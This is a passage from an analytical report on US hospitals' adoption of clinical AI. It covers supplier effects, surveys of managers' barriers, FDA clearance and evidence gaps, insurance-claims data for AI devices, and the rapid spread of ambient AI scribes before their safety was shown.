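Convenience may explain part of the supplier effect. A tool that comes with the record system needs no separate contract and less technical work, and staff find it on the screens they already use. Hospitals that used AI from their EHR supplier in 2025 reported about 2.5 more uses of AI, out of a list of 16, than similar adopters that did not. Convenience cannot explain all of the effect, because 85% of hospitals with generative AI got at least some of it from outside companies, and Epic customers were still ahead. Managers may also trust a long-time supplier. If so, trust matters to adoption, but it comes from familiarity with the supplier, which a certificate would not change. The survey cannot separate this trust from convenience. Familiarity is also a poor guide to quality. Poon and colleagues point out that recent studies have cast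 doubt on the accuracy of sepsis models that hospitals have run for years.

Membership of a hospital group has a large effect in two of the analyses and none in the third, by Everson and colleagues. They probably found no effect because they adjusted for experience with predictive AI, which is common in hospital groups and would account for much of the effect of membership. Before any adjustment, 38% of hospitals in groups were early adopters, compared with 16% of independent ones.

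Money matters too, though less than the supplier does. Hospitals in the top fifth for operating margin, the share of income left after running costs, were 5.9 percentage points more likely than others to be using generative AI in 2024 rather than planning it. Hospitals with the most patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were 8.9 points less likely. In 2025, use was about five points lower in the most deprived areas.

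The same traits that predict adoption predict testing. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 76% of those in hospital groups tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The figure was 80% for customers of the leading EHR supplier and 52% for the rest. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the 2023 survey, where better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. This matches the made-up example of rich and poor hospitals, where testing and adoption rise together because both cost money. Everson and colleagues adjusted for the traits they could measure, and testing still predicted adoption. But a trait the survey did not record, such as an enthusiastic head of IT, could account for much of the remaining 23 points.

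One result suggests that beliefs about safety affect adoption even when nobody has tested the tools. In 2025, critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 8.2 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but there was no significant gap for generative AI. Richwine and colleagues think generative AI spread more evenly partly because people see its administrative uses as low-risk, and partly because it depends less on well-organised data. If they are right about the first reason, these hospitals judged risk by the kind of task a tool did, without needing evidence about the tool itself.

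### What health systems say holds them back

Another way to test the claim is to ask managers directly. Poon and colleagues surveyed 43 large non-profit health systems in autumn 2024 and had them rank six barriers to AI. The share that put each barrier first or second was:

- immature AI tools, 77%
- financial concerns, 47%
- regulatory uncertainty, 40%
- low use by clinicians, 17%
- too little in-house expertise or technology, 14%
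- lack of support from leaders, 7%

The top answer gives the trust view only ambiguous support. A manager could call a tool immature because it lacks good evidence, or because it is inaccurate, clumsy or slow, and the list had no option for missing proof of safety. The health systems' own results make the second meaning more likely. Among those that had at least begun work on AI for diagnosis, 19% reported a high degree of success, compared with 53% for clinical documentation. Immaturity did not prevent purchases either, since 90% of the systems had deployed AI for imaging in at least some areas, more than for any other use. Regulatory uncertainty, in third place, fits both the trust view and the paperwork view, because a manager might want clearer rules or fewer of them.

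The systems seem to use AI more to reduce the burden on staff than to improve safety. Seventy-two per cent put reducing that burden among their top two goals, and 56% put patient safety and quality there. When they judged a tool, 74% always measured how much people used it. Later surveys have found similar motives. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) covers a survey of 120 health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights. The share using at least one AI application rose from 59% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, which the firm's chief executive attributed to staff shortages and financial pressure.

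In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of respondents called validation of safety and efficacy important for bringing AI into practice, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. But more than 80% of the 1,692 physicians surveyed already used AI at work, about double the share in 2023. That includes most of those who called validation important. Some may be satisfied with the evidence they have, and some may use AI only for tasks where they think a mistake would do little harm.

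A 2026 survey by the research centre of UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the firm KLAS Research found that executives at large health systems saw limited resources, time and specialist staff as the leading barriers (*Validation and Trust*, 2026). In Poon's earlier survey, only 14% of systems had ranked expertise or technology as a top barrier. But the 2026 survey covered just 25 executives, so the change may come from who took part and which answers they could choose.

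In that small group, testing was almost universal, so it could no longer explain who adopts. Ninety-two per cent of the organisations evaluated outside companies' AI before deploying it, and more than 90% had deployed some. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* shows that what counted as evaluation varied a great deal, with some organisations running formal test cases with the supplier and others holding a limited pilot. Only 44% had a dedicated place to test AI. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports similar findings from finance chiefs in 2025. Seventy per cent of their systems had some process for governing AI, but only 18% had a mature one, and even among those, half lacked the resources to put AI tools in place.

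Local evaluation takes staff and time that managers say they lack. If a government required it without paying for it, the burden would fall hardest on independent hospitals, which test least and already trail in adoption. Large groups with testing teams would need to change much less. The requirement could therefore slow adoption at independent hospitals, even if the added evidence made their managers more confident in the tools.

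## How much are AI devices used after regulators clear them?

FDA clearance is the most formal assurance of safety that most clinical AI in the United States gets. If that assurance were enough to drive adoption, cleared devices would be widely used. Insurance claims, the bills that hospitals and clinics send to insurers, are a partial check on this. Claims for AI services grew quickly between 2018 and 2023, but from almost nothing, and a large part of them were for one product that analyses blood flow to the heart. Much of the AI that hospitals use doesn't appear in claims, so claims give only a minimum for use, and a device with no claims may still be in use.

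### What a maker has to show

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The software company IntuitionLabs (2026) puts the total authorised by the end of 2025 at 1,451. It notes that the FDA compiles the list from AI-related terms in its public summaries and cautions that it is "not a comprehensive resource". The list also leaves out AI that the law does not treat as a medical device.

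Makers can take one of three routes to the American market. Premarket approval is the strictest and applies to devices that could seriously injure patients. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and the maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. The 510(k) route requires the maker to show that the device is equivalent to an older one, called the "predicate". Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023, 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

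A predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and about a third of AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back to devices with no AI. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) that gaps in evidence can therefore pass from one generation of devices to the next. Equivalence to a predicate also reveals little about how a device compares with its current rivals. According to *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of AI that assesses plaque in the heart's arteries, clearance does not establish that competing products would agree.

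The public evidence for these devices is often thin. Of the FDA's summaries for the 691 devices, 47% omitted the study design, 53% the sample size and 96% the patients' demographics. Six cited a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. The FDA's reviewers may have seen data that the summaries leave out, because the agency does not publish everything it receives. But hospitals can judge a device only on the evidence available to them, and 419 of the devices also had no related paper in a peer-reviewed journal.

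Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of the 1,357 AI devices listed in the FDA's database and a radiology catalogue on 5 December 2025. They followed links to trial registrations in the FDA's summaries and searched the medical literature for device names alongside words such as mortality and readmission. They found registered trials for only 34 devices, and peer-reviewed publications from those trials for 12. Three devices had a trial whose main measure was something patients would experience, such as death, a stroke, a readmission or a change in quality of life. Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for benefit, and three measured things like the speed of work. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the registered trials.

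The figure of three is probably an undercount. The FDA's summary would not include a trial that began after clearance, and an automated search could miss it if the paper called the software by another name. But even ten times as many would be only about 2% of devices. A stronger objection is that some devices don't need an outcome trial. The FDA's list includes complete PET scanners with an AI feature, and a test of image quality may be enough for those. Outcome trials matter most for devices that influence who gets treated, and only three of the 34 trials tested a device that guides treatment.

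Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, who co-wrote the study, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that "clearance is the beginning of due diligence, not the end" (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). He advised buyers to ask the maker what its trial's registration number and main measure were, whether the patients resembled their own, and whom the trial excluded. A hospital that follows this advice does much of the checking that officials hope a certificate would make unnecessary.

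### What insurance claims record

American providers bill insurers using CPT codes, which are standard codes for medical services. Some codes cover services that only AI software performs, so researchers can estimate how often clinicians use the software by counting claims with those codes. In a database of 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023, mostly from commercial insurers, only two AI uses had more than 10,000 claims. Analysis of coronary artery disease had about 67,000, and screening for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes, had about 15,000. Two AI procedures had a code but no claims. The codes had a median age of about a year, which accounts for some of the low numbers.

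Later analyses cover Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (Zink, Boone and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of traditional Medicare, which pays providers directly, to count every claim for one AI service, the analysis of coronary blood flow. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, by the consultancy Manatt, covers all AI billing codes and includes Medicare's private plans. *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* (Morton, 2025) reports a study of only the AI services that radiologists billed to traditional Medicare. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers commercially insured adults.

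| What the analysis counted | Source | 2018 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary flow analysis, traditional Medicare | Zink and colleagues | 1,083 | 12,363 (2022) |
| All AI codes, all Medicare | Manatt | 4,135 | 157,956 (2023) |
| AI services radiologists billed to traditional Medicare | Morton | 1,507 | 53,586 (2023) |
| AI services Medicare paid radiologists for | Morton | 424 | 17,014 (2023) |
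| AI services for commercially insured adults | Zhang, Jin and colleagues | 335 | 6,939 (2023) |

Percentage growth is a poor guide to how common these services are, because every count starts close to zero. Among 16 million commercially insured adults, about one in 1,900 received any of them over six years. In Medicare, state rates in 2023 ranged from 0.014% of patients in Vermont to about 1.3% in Minnesota. Claims also outnumber patients, with Medicare's 157,956 claims in 2023 covering 104,769 people.

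A few services made up most of the total. Coronary flow analysis accounted for three-quarters of the commercial services and 91% of the radiology services that Medicare paid for. In 2023, the first year of its billing code, nearly 40,000 Medicare patients had an AI analysis of an electrocardiogram, more than a third of all Medicare patients who received an AI service that year. Manatt links their number to a Mayo Clinic trial, which would also explain Minnesota's lead, so a good part of that year's total may have come from research rather than from clinics deciding to buy a cleared product.

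### How coronary flow analysis spread

When a heart artery is narrow, doctors need to know whether the narrowing restricts blood flow enough to treat. They can measure this directly by threading a wire into the artery and dividing the pressure beyond the narrowing by the pressure before it, a ratio called the fractional flow reserve. HeartFlow uses AI to estimate this ratio from a CT scan, and was the only company supplying such a product in the period Zink and colleagues studied. The hospital sends the scan to HeartFlow over the internet, a technician there runs the analysis, and the doctor has the result within a few hours. HeartFlow charges for each use or by subscription.

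The FDA had authorised the product by 2016, and Medicare began to pay hospitals for it in 2018. By 2022, annual claims had risen more than elevenfold, and the number of hospitals that billed for it had risen from 66 to 323. The average number of claims per hospital therefore more than doubled, though this figure is rough because some of the 2022 claims came from doctors' offices, which Medicare began to pay that year.

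Most hospitals that adopted the analysis rarely used it. Among the 343 hospitals that billed for it, the median hospital submitted 30 claims in the five years, and the fifth that used it most submitted two-thirds of all claims. Of the patients who had a diagnostic CT scan of their coronary arteries, 2.2% also had the AI analysis. That share may be reasonable, because a patient whose scan shows clear arteries doesn't need a flow analysis. Zink and colleagues did not judge how many patients should have had one.

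Equipment limited adoption too. Only about 43% of hospitals performed this kind of CT scan, and 17% of those billed for the AI analysis. Hospitals that billed for it averaged 438 beds, compared with 241 for hospitals that performed the scan without the AI. They were also more likely to be profitable and to belong to a hospital group, as were the adopters in the national hospital surveys.

It is hard to say how much of the growth Medicare's payment caused, and Zink and colleagues make no claim about it. Cardiology societies had endorsed the test in their guidelines, including one from 2021, so doctors had a clinical reason to order it as well as a financial one. HeartFlow also gave clinicians about $2.6 million in meals, consulting fees, travel and similar payments between 2017 and 2023, out of $59.3 million that makers of AI devices gave to 46,315 clinicians, according to *Characterizing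 industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025). Clinicians at large teaching hospitals were more likely to receive such payments, which may have encouraged them to use AI or may have gone to people who already did.

Bergman and colleagues suggest that these payments are linked to how weak a signal clearance is. A hospital that cannot evaluate AI itself, and is unsure how rigorous the FDA's review was, may rely more on its relationship with the maker or on an enthusiastic doctor. The researchers did not test this idea, but it fits the large effect of suppliers in the hospital surveys.

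### Billing codes and payment

Most cleared devices have no billing code of their own. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by Serif Health, a firm that analyses insurers' prices, covers 21 groups of billable AI procedures under 48 codes. The FDA's list has more than 1,600 devices. Several devices can share a code, but the difference is far too large for sharing to explain.

A billing code does not guarantee payment. The American Medical Association issues temporary codes for new services and permanent codes for established ones. According to *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (2026), a temporary code lets a provider document a service but does not require anyone to pay for it. Coronary flow analysis has since gained a permanent code. Manatt found that in 2023 the retinal exam was the only AI service on its list with a standard national payment from Medicare. Medicare's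 regional contractors set the prices for the others.

For every service in these analyses, recorded use began after the service got its own billing code, partly because claims for it can't be counted before then, even if many clinics use it. The coronary codes were also introduced more than two years before the next group of AI codes, so some of their lead comes from having existed longer. Use after the codes were introduced is more informative, and it indicates that payment plays a real but limited role.

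Radiologists billed traditional Medicare for 83,392 AI services between 2018 and 2023, and Medicare paid for 47% of them. Based on Morton's counts, Medicare paid for about 78% of the services billed from 2019 to 2022 but only 32% in 2023, when radiologists billed for nearly twice as many as in the previous four years combined. Over the whole period, radiologists received $8 million and missed out on another $16.4 million. The researchers could not tell why Medicare refused so many claims.

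*SaMD-based AI is poised to 'transform clinical care'*, by Yee, reported a 2025 commentary in which Joshua Liao, a physician and co-author of that study, and colleagues argued that adoption "remains limited by evolving but nascent reimbursement policies". The 2023 figures support this only in part. Radiologists might have used AI even more if Medicare had paid reliably, but their billing rose even though Medicare refused two-thirds of claims. However, Medicare refuses claims after the service, so radiologists may have expected to be paid, and any discouraging effect would appear only in later years.

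A high insurance payment does not guarantee that an AI device will be used much. In late 2022, the insurer Anthem's median negotiated price for an AI analysis of liver scans in California and New York was about $693, but by mid-2023 a database of 11 billion insurance claims contained only about 2,400 for that analysis.

### Diabetic eye screening

Screening for diabetic retinopathy is a good test of whether assurance and payment are enough to drive adoption, because AI for it has had both for years. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, and early treatment prevents most of the resulting blindness. Two American medical associations recommend a yearly eye exam for people with diabetes, and a national set of quality measures tracks whether patients get one. Only 50% to 60% of Medicare patients with diabetes get the exam, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence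 for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (2024). The rate is 30% to 40% in smaller health systems and among low-income patients in cities.

LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, is meant to close this gap. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retina, and the software decides, without a specialist, whether the patient should see one. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, compared its answers with those of an expert reading centre for 900 people in primary care. It detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it, beating preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. About 24% of participants had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 similar people, the software would correctly refer about 208, miss about 30 and refer about 71 unnecessarily.

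Based on this trial, the FDA authorised the software in 2018 through the more demanding De Novo route. The trial measured accuracy, so Abulibdeh and colleagues would not count it as a test of patient outcomes. But it was prospective and took place in the kind of clinic that would use the tool, and most AI devices have much weaker evidence. The exam can also reach people who would otherwise miss it. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* describes a paediatric setting where screening rates rose from 49% to 95% with AI, which gives a result during the visit in about ten minutes.

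A billing code for AI retinal exams took effect in January 2021. Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2024) describes a study by Shah, Sokol and colleagues of records from 62 American healthcare organisations. From 2021 to 2023, 3,440 patients had the AI exam, about 2% of those who had any of the eye-imaging tests the study tracked and less than 0.1% of all patients with diabetes. The rate hardly changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023.

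Over the same period, use of older forms of remote imaging, in which a person reads the photograph, rose by 185%. Clinics were expanding remote screening, but few chose AI to read the photographs. The low use of AI is therefore hard to explain by a lack of interest in screening or the difficulty of putting cameras in clinics.

The flat trend may not hold for the whole country. Use of retinal AI grew steeply up to mid-2023 in the database of 11 billion claims. More than 80% of the AI patients in the study by Shah and colleagues lived in the South, which suggests that a few organisations performed most of the exams. The study's 62 organisations may also include few of the small clinics that the tool was built for. Overall use was low in both sources.

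Payment may explain some of this. Medicare rejected the value that an American Medical Association committee had recommended for the AI exam, and its regional contractors set lower rates, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*. By 2023, the national rate was $45.75. Zink and colleagues' totals work out at about $640 per claim for coronary flow analysis, 14 times as much. The two services have very different costs, so the comparison does not show which is more profitable, but a small fee makes it harder for a clinic to recover its investment. For example, if a clinic spent $15,000 on a camera and installation and paid a software fee of $25 per exam, it would keep $20.75 from each exam and need more than 720 exams to break even, before paying any staff. These costs are invented, but a small practice could easily take years to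 screen that many patients.

The two tools also fit into care differently. Coronary flow analysis uses a scan the patient has already had and helps a specialist make a pending decision. The retinal exam adds a step to a primary care visit, and the patient who benefits may not notice for years.

Evidence of accuracy has kept accumulating. A review pooled 17 studies and 162,695 exams of EyeArt, a rival system, and found that it detected 95% of cases and correctly cleared 81% of people without the disease. Eyes On Eyecare (2025), which reported on the review, still called real-world uptake minimal, citing the same 3,440 exams. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), which presents three trials of another system, reports that more than half of patients with diabetes miss their yearly exam even in rich countries.

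The best sign of wider use today comes from the maker of LumineticsCore, which says more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). Even if 1,000 clinics each examined ten patients a week for 50 weeks, they would reach only 500,000 people a year, a little over 1% of the roughly 40 million Americans with diabetes.

England has achieved high uptake of diabetic eye screening without AI. Its national programme began in 2003, and by 2017–18 it was screening 2.2 million people a year, with an uptake of 82.7% and human graders reading the photographs, according to *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (*Retinal Physician*, 2026). The English and American health systems differ in many ways, but England's record suggests that the shortfall in American screening owes more to how clinics organise and pay for it than to doubts about whether people or AI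 can read the photographs accurately.

### What claims leave out

Much of the AI in hospitals never produces a claim of its own. Medicare usually pays a hospital a lump sum for an inpatient stay, so the hospital doesn't bill separately for software. The stroke program that Thomas Keane described at the HHS event could run on every suspected stroke in a hospital without appearing in these counts. From 2018 to 2023, Medicare paid for only 30 AI services by radiologists in emergency rooms. Zhang, Jin and colleagues add that their count omits AI built into scanners and AI that hospitals install on their own systems or run through the electronic health record.

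Nearly all the large health systems that Poon and colleagues surveyed had deployed some AI for imaging, while insurance claims suggest that only a tiny share of patients receive any AI service. A hospital may use several imaging tools every day and bill for none of them, which helps explain the difference. The claims data also end in 2023, before hospitals' use of generative AI took off and before the FDA cleared several hundred more devices.

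Insurance claims probably also exaggerate the link between payment and use. Clinics have little reason to file claims they expect insurers to refuse, so claims will undercount services that don't pay well more than services that do. When payment begins, clinics may also start billing for analyses they were already performing, which would make use seem to grow faster than it did. Makers of cloud-based software could supply much better figures, because every analysis passes through their servers, but they rarely publish where or how often customers use their products.

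The FDA authorized AI devices for coronary flow analysis, retinal screening and liver analysis, but their use still differed enormously, so something other than clearance must account for the difference. Clearance allows a maker to sell its device. Whether hospitals and clinics then use it seems to depend much more on how much they are paid for using it, what equipment it needs and whether it helps with a decision that clinicians already have to make.

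## Why did AI note-taking spread before its safety was shown?

Ambient scribes, which draft notes from the audio of a visit, are the best evidence against the claim that hospitals wait for proof of safety. American hospitals adopted them widely without FDA clearance and before anyone had published a randomised trial. Clinicians wanted less paperwork and noticed the difference almost immediately. The main safeguard is that a clinician reads each draft before signing it, but researchers know little about how well that works.

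### How far scribes had spread by mid-2025

US regulators generally do not class AI scribes as medical devices (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, 2026), so makers can sell them without clearance. The five academic health systems in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) began offering scribes from June 2023.

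In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), two researchers at Emory University counted the hospitals that had AI scribes two years later. Epic's online marketplace for other companies' software listed 12 scribes in June 2025. With Epic's permission, the researchers identified the health systems that had installed at least one of them or were doing so, then matched hospitals to those systems by website address. Of the 2,784 hospitals that used Epic's record system, 1,744 (62.6%) belonged to one of those health systems.

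This count doesn't depend on which hospitals answer a survey, but it can overstate adoption because a hospital counts as an adopter if its health system has a scribe anywhere, even in one clinic or not yet fully installed. It can also understate adoption because it leaves out scribes at hospitals without Epic. The 1,744 adopters alone were 27% of all the US hospitals on the researchers' list.

The researchers also estimated how likely adoption was for hospitals that differed in one trait but were otherwise similar.

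| Trait | Less likely to adopt | More likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Workload for each member of staff | Lowest quarter, 61.7% | Highest quarter, 73.1% |
| Operating margin | Lowest quarter, 58.0% | Highest quarter, 67.6% |
| Location | Outside a metropolitan area, 54.3% | Metropolitan area, 64.7% |
| Ownership | For-profit, 28.8%; government, 45.0% | Non-profit, 70.2% |

Workload here means a year's outpatient visits and inpatient days divided by the number of full-time staff. After adjustment, hospitals with more total visits were no more likely to adopt, so having too few staff for the work seems to matter more than being busy. This fits the idea that hospitals buy scribes to relieve a burden, and the effect of margins suggests they must also be able to afford them.

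The ownership result fits poorly with the trust view. For-profit hospitals tested their predictive models more than any other kind of hospital in 2024, yet they were by far the least likely to have an AI scribe. The Emory study did not measure testing, though, and a few large for-profit groups may have decided for most of those hospitals.

### When the evidence arrived

| Date | Adoption | Published evidence |
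|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Large health systems begin offering scribes; 31.5% of hospitals use generative AI in the EHR by 2024 | Mostly reports from single health systems on time and clinicians' experience |
| January 2025 | Many health systems expand their use | A controlled study finds few significant benefits |
| June 2025 | 62.6% of Epic hospitals belong to a system with a scribe | |
| July 2025 | | A test of six scribes finds omissions in all of them |
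| November 2025 | | The first two randomised trials |
| April 2026 | | A time study in five health systems, a count of errors in one pilot, and a comparison with human notes |
| May 2026 | | An audit of 20 scribes approved in Ontario |

Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote an editorial about the randomised trials, noted on OncoDaily that they came two years after the tools' release. One trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to one of two scribes or neither for two months. One scribe, Nabla, cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. The other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no significant difference. UCLA Health's own announcement, *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, called this the first rigorous evidence for a technology "already deployed across thousands of healthcare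 facilities nationwide".

In the other trial, described in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, 66 clinicians in Wisconsin started using a scribe in three waves. The scribe reduced their exhaustion but did not significantly increase their professional fulfilment, according to Consultant360.

Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, before and after the scribes arrived. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes (about 10%) on documentation, but only 13 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. They saw about one more patient every two weeks, which brought in an estimated $167 a month in extra revenue. Clinicians mostly chose whether to have a scribe,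 so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

These studies mainly measured time and clinicians' wellbeing, so even the evidence that came after wide adoption provides little information about patients' safety. Physicians in the UCLA trial did rate how often they noticed clinically significant mistakes, and their average answer was close to "occasionally". They also reported one mild adverse event.

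Researchers have learned more about safety by counting errors in drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a pilot at UC Davis Health in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. Among those 356 drafts:

- 18% left out something the physician would have included
- 11.5% contained something the AI had made up
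- 9.3% misreported something from the visit or included it by mistake
- 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

One draft told a patient to take aspirin for ankle pain, though the physician had not proposed it. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and judged their own visits, so another group might have found more or fewer errors.

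In a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who did not know who had written each note scored the human ones higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The Hospitalist reported an especially large gap for a patient with back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. The clinicians were not seeing patients while they wrote, and nobody edited the AI drafts, so the gap is probably smaller between the notes that end up in patients' records.

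The order of publication may also make hospitals look more careless than they were. UC Davis ran its pilot in July and August 2024 to check safety before a wider launch, but the results were not published until April 2026. Other hospitals may have had unpublished evidence too. The UC Davis pilot found made-up content in more than one in ten drafts, yet the health system went on to plan a broader launch with monitoring. The evidence seems to have affected how it used AI scribes more than whether it used them.

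### Why hospitals did not wait

Doctors can feel the benefit of a scribe within days, without needing a trial. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out a novelty effect, but the fall in exhaustion in the Wisconsin trial suggests that much of the relief is real. The relief also seems larger than the time savings would predict. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, the five-system study's senior author, said those savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

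Clinicians could adopt AI note-taking without thinking the notes were good. *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* reports interviews with physicians who had used a scribe. They were largely negative about its accuracy and style, especially the length of the notes and the editing required. But they were positive about its effect on their workload and on the attention they could give patients, and the ease of editing helped persuade them to adopt it. If distrust of the output had been the main obstacle, these physicians should have been reluctant users.

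Many of a scribe's errors are also obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language draft that replaced pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, with *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". A cardiologist can correct that in seconds, but a clinician who receives a false alarm from a sepsis model may not find out for hours. The spread of scribes is therefore weak evidence of how readily clinicians would adopt tools whose output they can't check on the spot.

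Integration with the record system also helped. All five academic health systems used Epic, and DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor accounted for more than 80% of scribe installations among Epic hospitals. The Wisconsin team's *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (August 2025) still listed difficulty with integration as a barrier to wider use, along with billing compliance and evaluation in practice. A marketplace of products that already work with the hospital's record system removes much of the integration problem.

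Hospitals also compete for doctors, and once some offer an AI scribe, others risk losing staff by refusing. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News (*Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*) that health systems had begun with strict calculations of financial return, but many were relaxing them because recruiting and retaining doctors is expensive. The Hospitalist quoted Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow, describing "enormous pressure" from clinicians.

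The role of marketing is harder to measure, and researchers have not separated the effect of sales campaigns from those of imitation and demand from doctors. But hospitals were expanding their use of scribes before there was good evidence. Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds* reported on a controlled study in which DAX users differed little from other clinicians, although heavy users spent about 7% less time on documentation. Over the previous year, many organisations, including Intermountain Health and WellSpan Health, had expanded their use of the product.

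### Approved lists and unapproved tools

In April 2025, Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, tried to give buyers some assurance by listing 20 approved scribe suppliers from which healthcare providers could buy. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), Supply Ontario had given all the bidders the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals had found inaccuracies in the notes from all 20 approved suppliers. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and the notes from nine contained made-up information.

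Those results had little effect on who got onto the list because accuracy was worth only 4% of the points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. A supplier could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified, so buyers could not rely on approval as a sign of accuracy.

Will Falk, a consultant who wrote a report on AI in Canadian healthcare, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit described scribes from 2024 and that newer models have improved on them. That is a fair criticism of using the audit's error rates to judge today's products. The scoring is still a problem, because it would give accuracy just as little weight if Supply Ontario used it again.

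Britain set a slightly firmer condition. According to the auditor, NHS England issued guidance in April 2025 directing NHS organisations to use only scribes that had gone through a safety assessment and were on the MHRA's register as Class I medical devices. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and makers generally declare their own products compliant. The requirement offers much less assurance than a trial or an independent inspection, but it does make a named company responsible for the product.

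Even light regulation may change a scribe's design. Sanmark and colleagues studied a Class I scribe at the Swedish provider Capio, where clinicians can't move a note into the patient's record until a mandatory review period ends. Managers can see how much clinicians edit, and monthly audits check for omissions and made-up content. Sanmark and colleagues say such safeguards are uncommon in unregulated tools, but some of the paper's authors work for the scribe's maker.

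Rules for approved products can't protect patients from tools that staff bring in themselves. In September 2024, an unapproved AI transcription tool belonging to a former staff member of an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting where people discussed patients. It automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Steering people towards a safe option is also hard. Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website that Ontario's civil service had approved, but it accounted for 6% of staff use of such sites from April to August 2025.

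Clinicians may behave differently from civil servants because they handle patients' records every day and answer to professional regulators. More than 80% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI at work, but that figure does not separate employer-approved tools from general chatbots or medical search tools that physicians chose themselves.

### How much clinicians use a scribe once they have one

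Clinicians who have a scribe often don't use it regularly. Physicians in the UCLA trial used theirs in only about 30% of visits. Among clinicians with known usage in the five-system study, 43% used their scribe for at least half of their notes. The share was 32% when everyone with missing data was counted as a light user. Use was higher in *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology*, a 2025 pilot in which nurse practitioners and similar staff used the scribe in 67% of visits. Individual rates ranged from 30% to 89%.

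Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians who used an AI scribe for at least half of their notes spent 27 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with 10 fewer for those who used it less. Practice may explain some of the difference, but clinicians whose visits suit a scribe are also likely to use it more.

KFF Health News reported expert estimates that a third of American providers had access to a scribe. If they all used it as often as the UCLA physicians did, scribes would draft the notes for only about one visit in ten, far less than the 62.6% adoption figure might suggest. These studies also do not show how many clinicians stop using a scribe after a year or two, because the UCLA trial lasted two months and the estimates in the five-system study are most reliable for the first five months.

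### Does a clinician's signature make a scribe safe?

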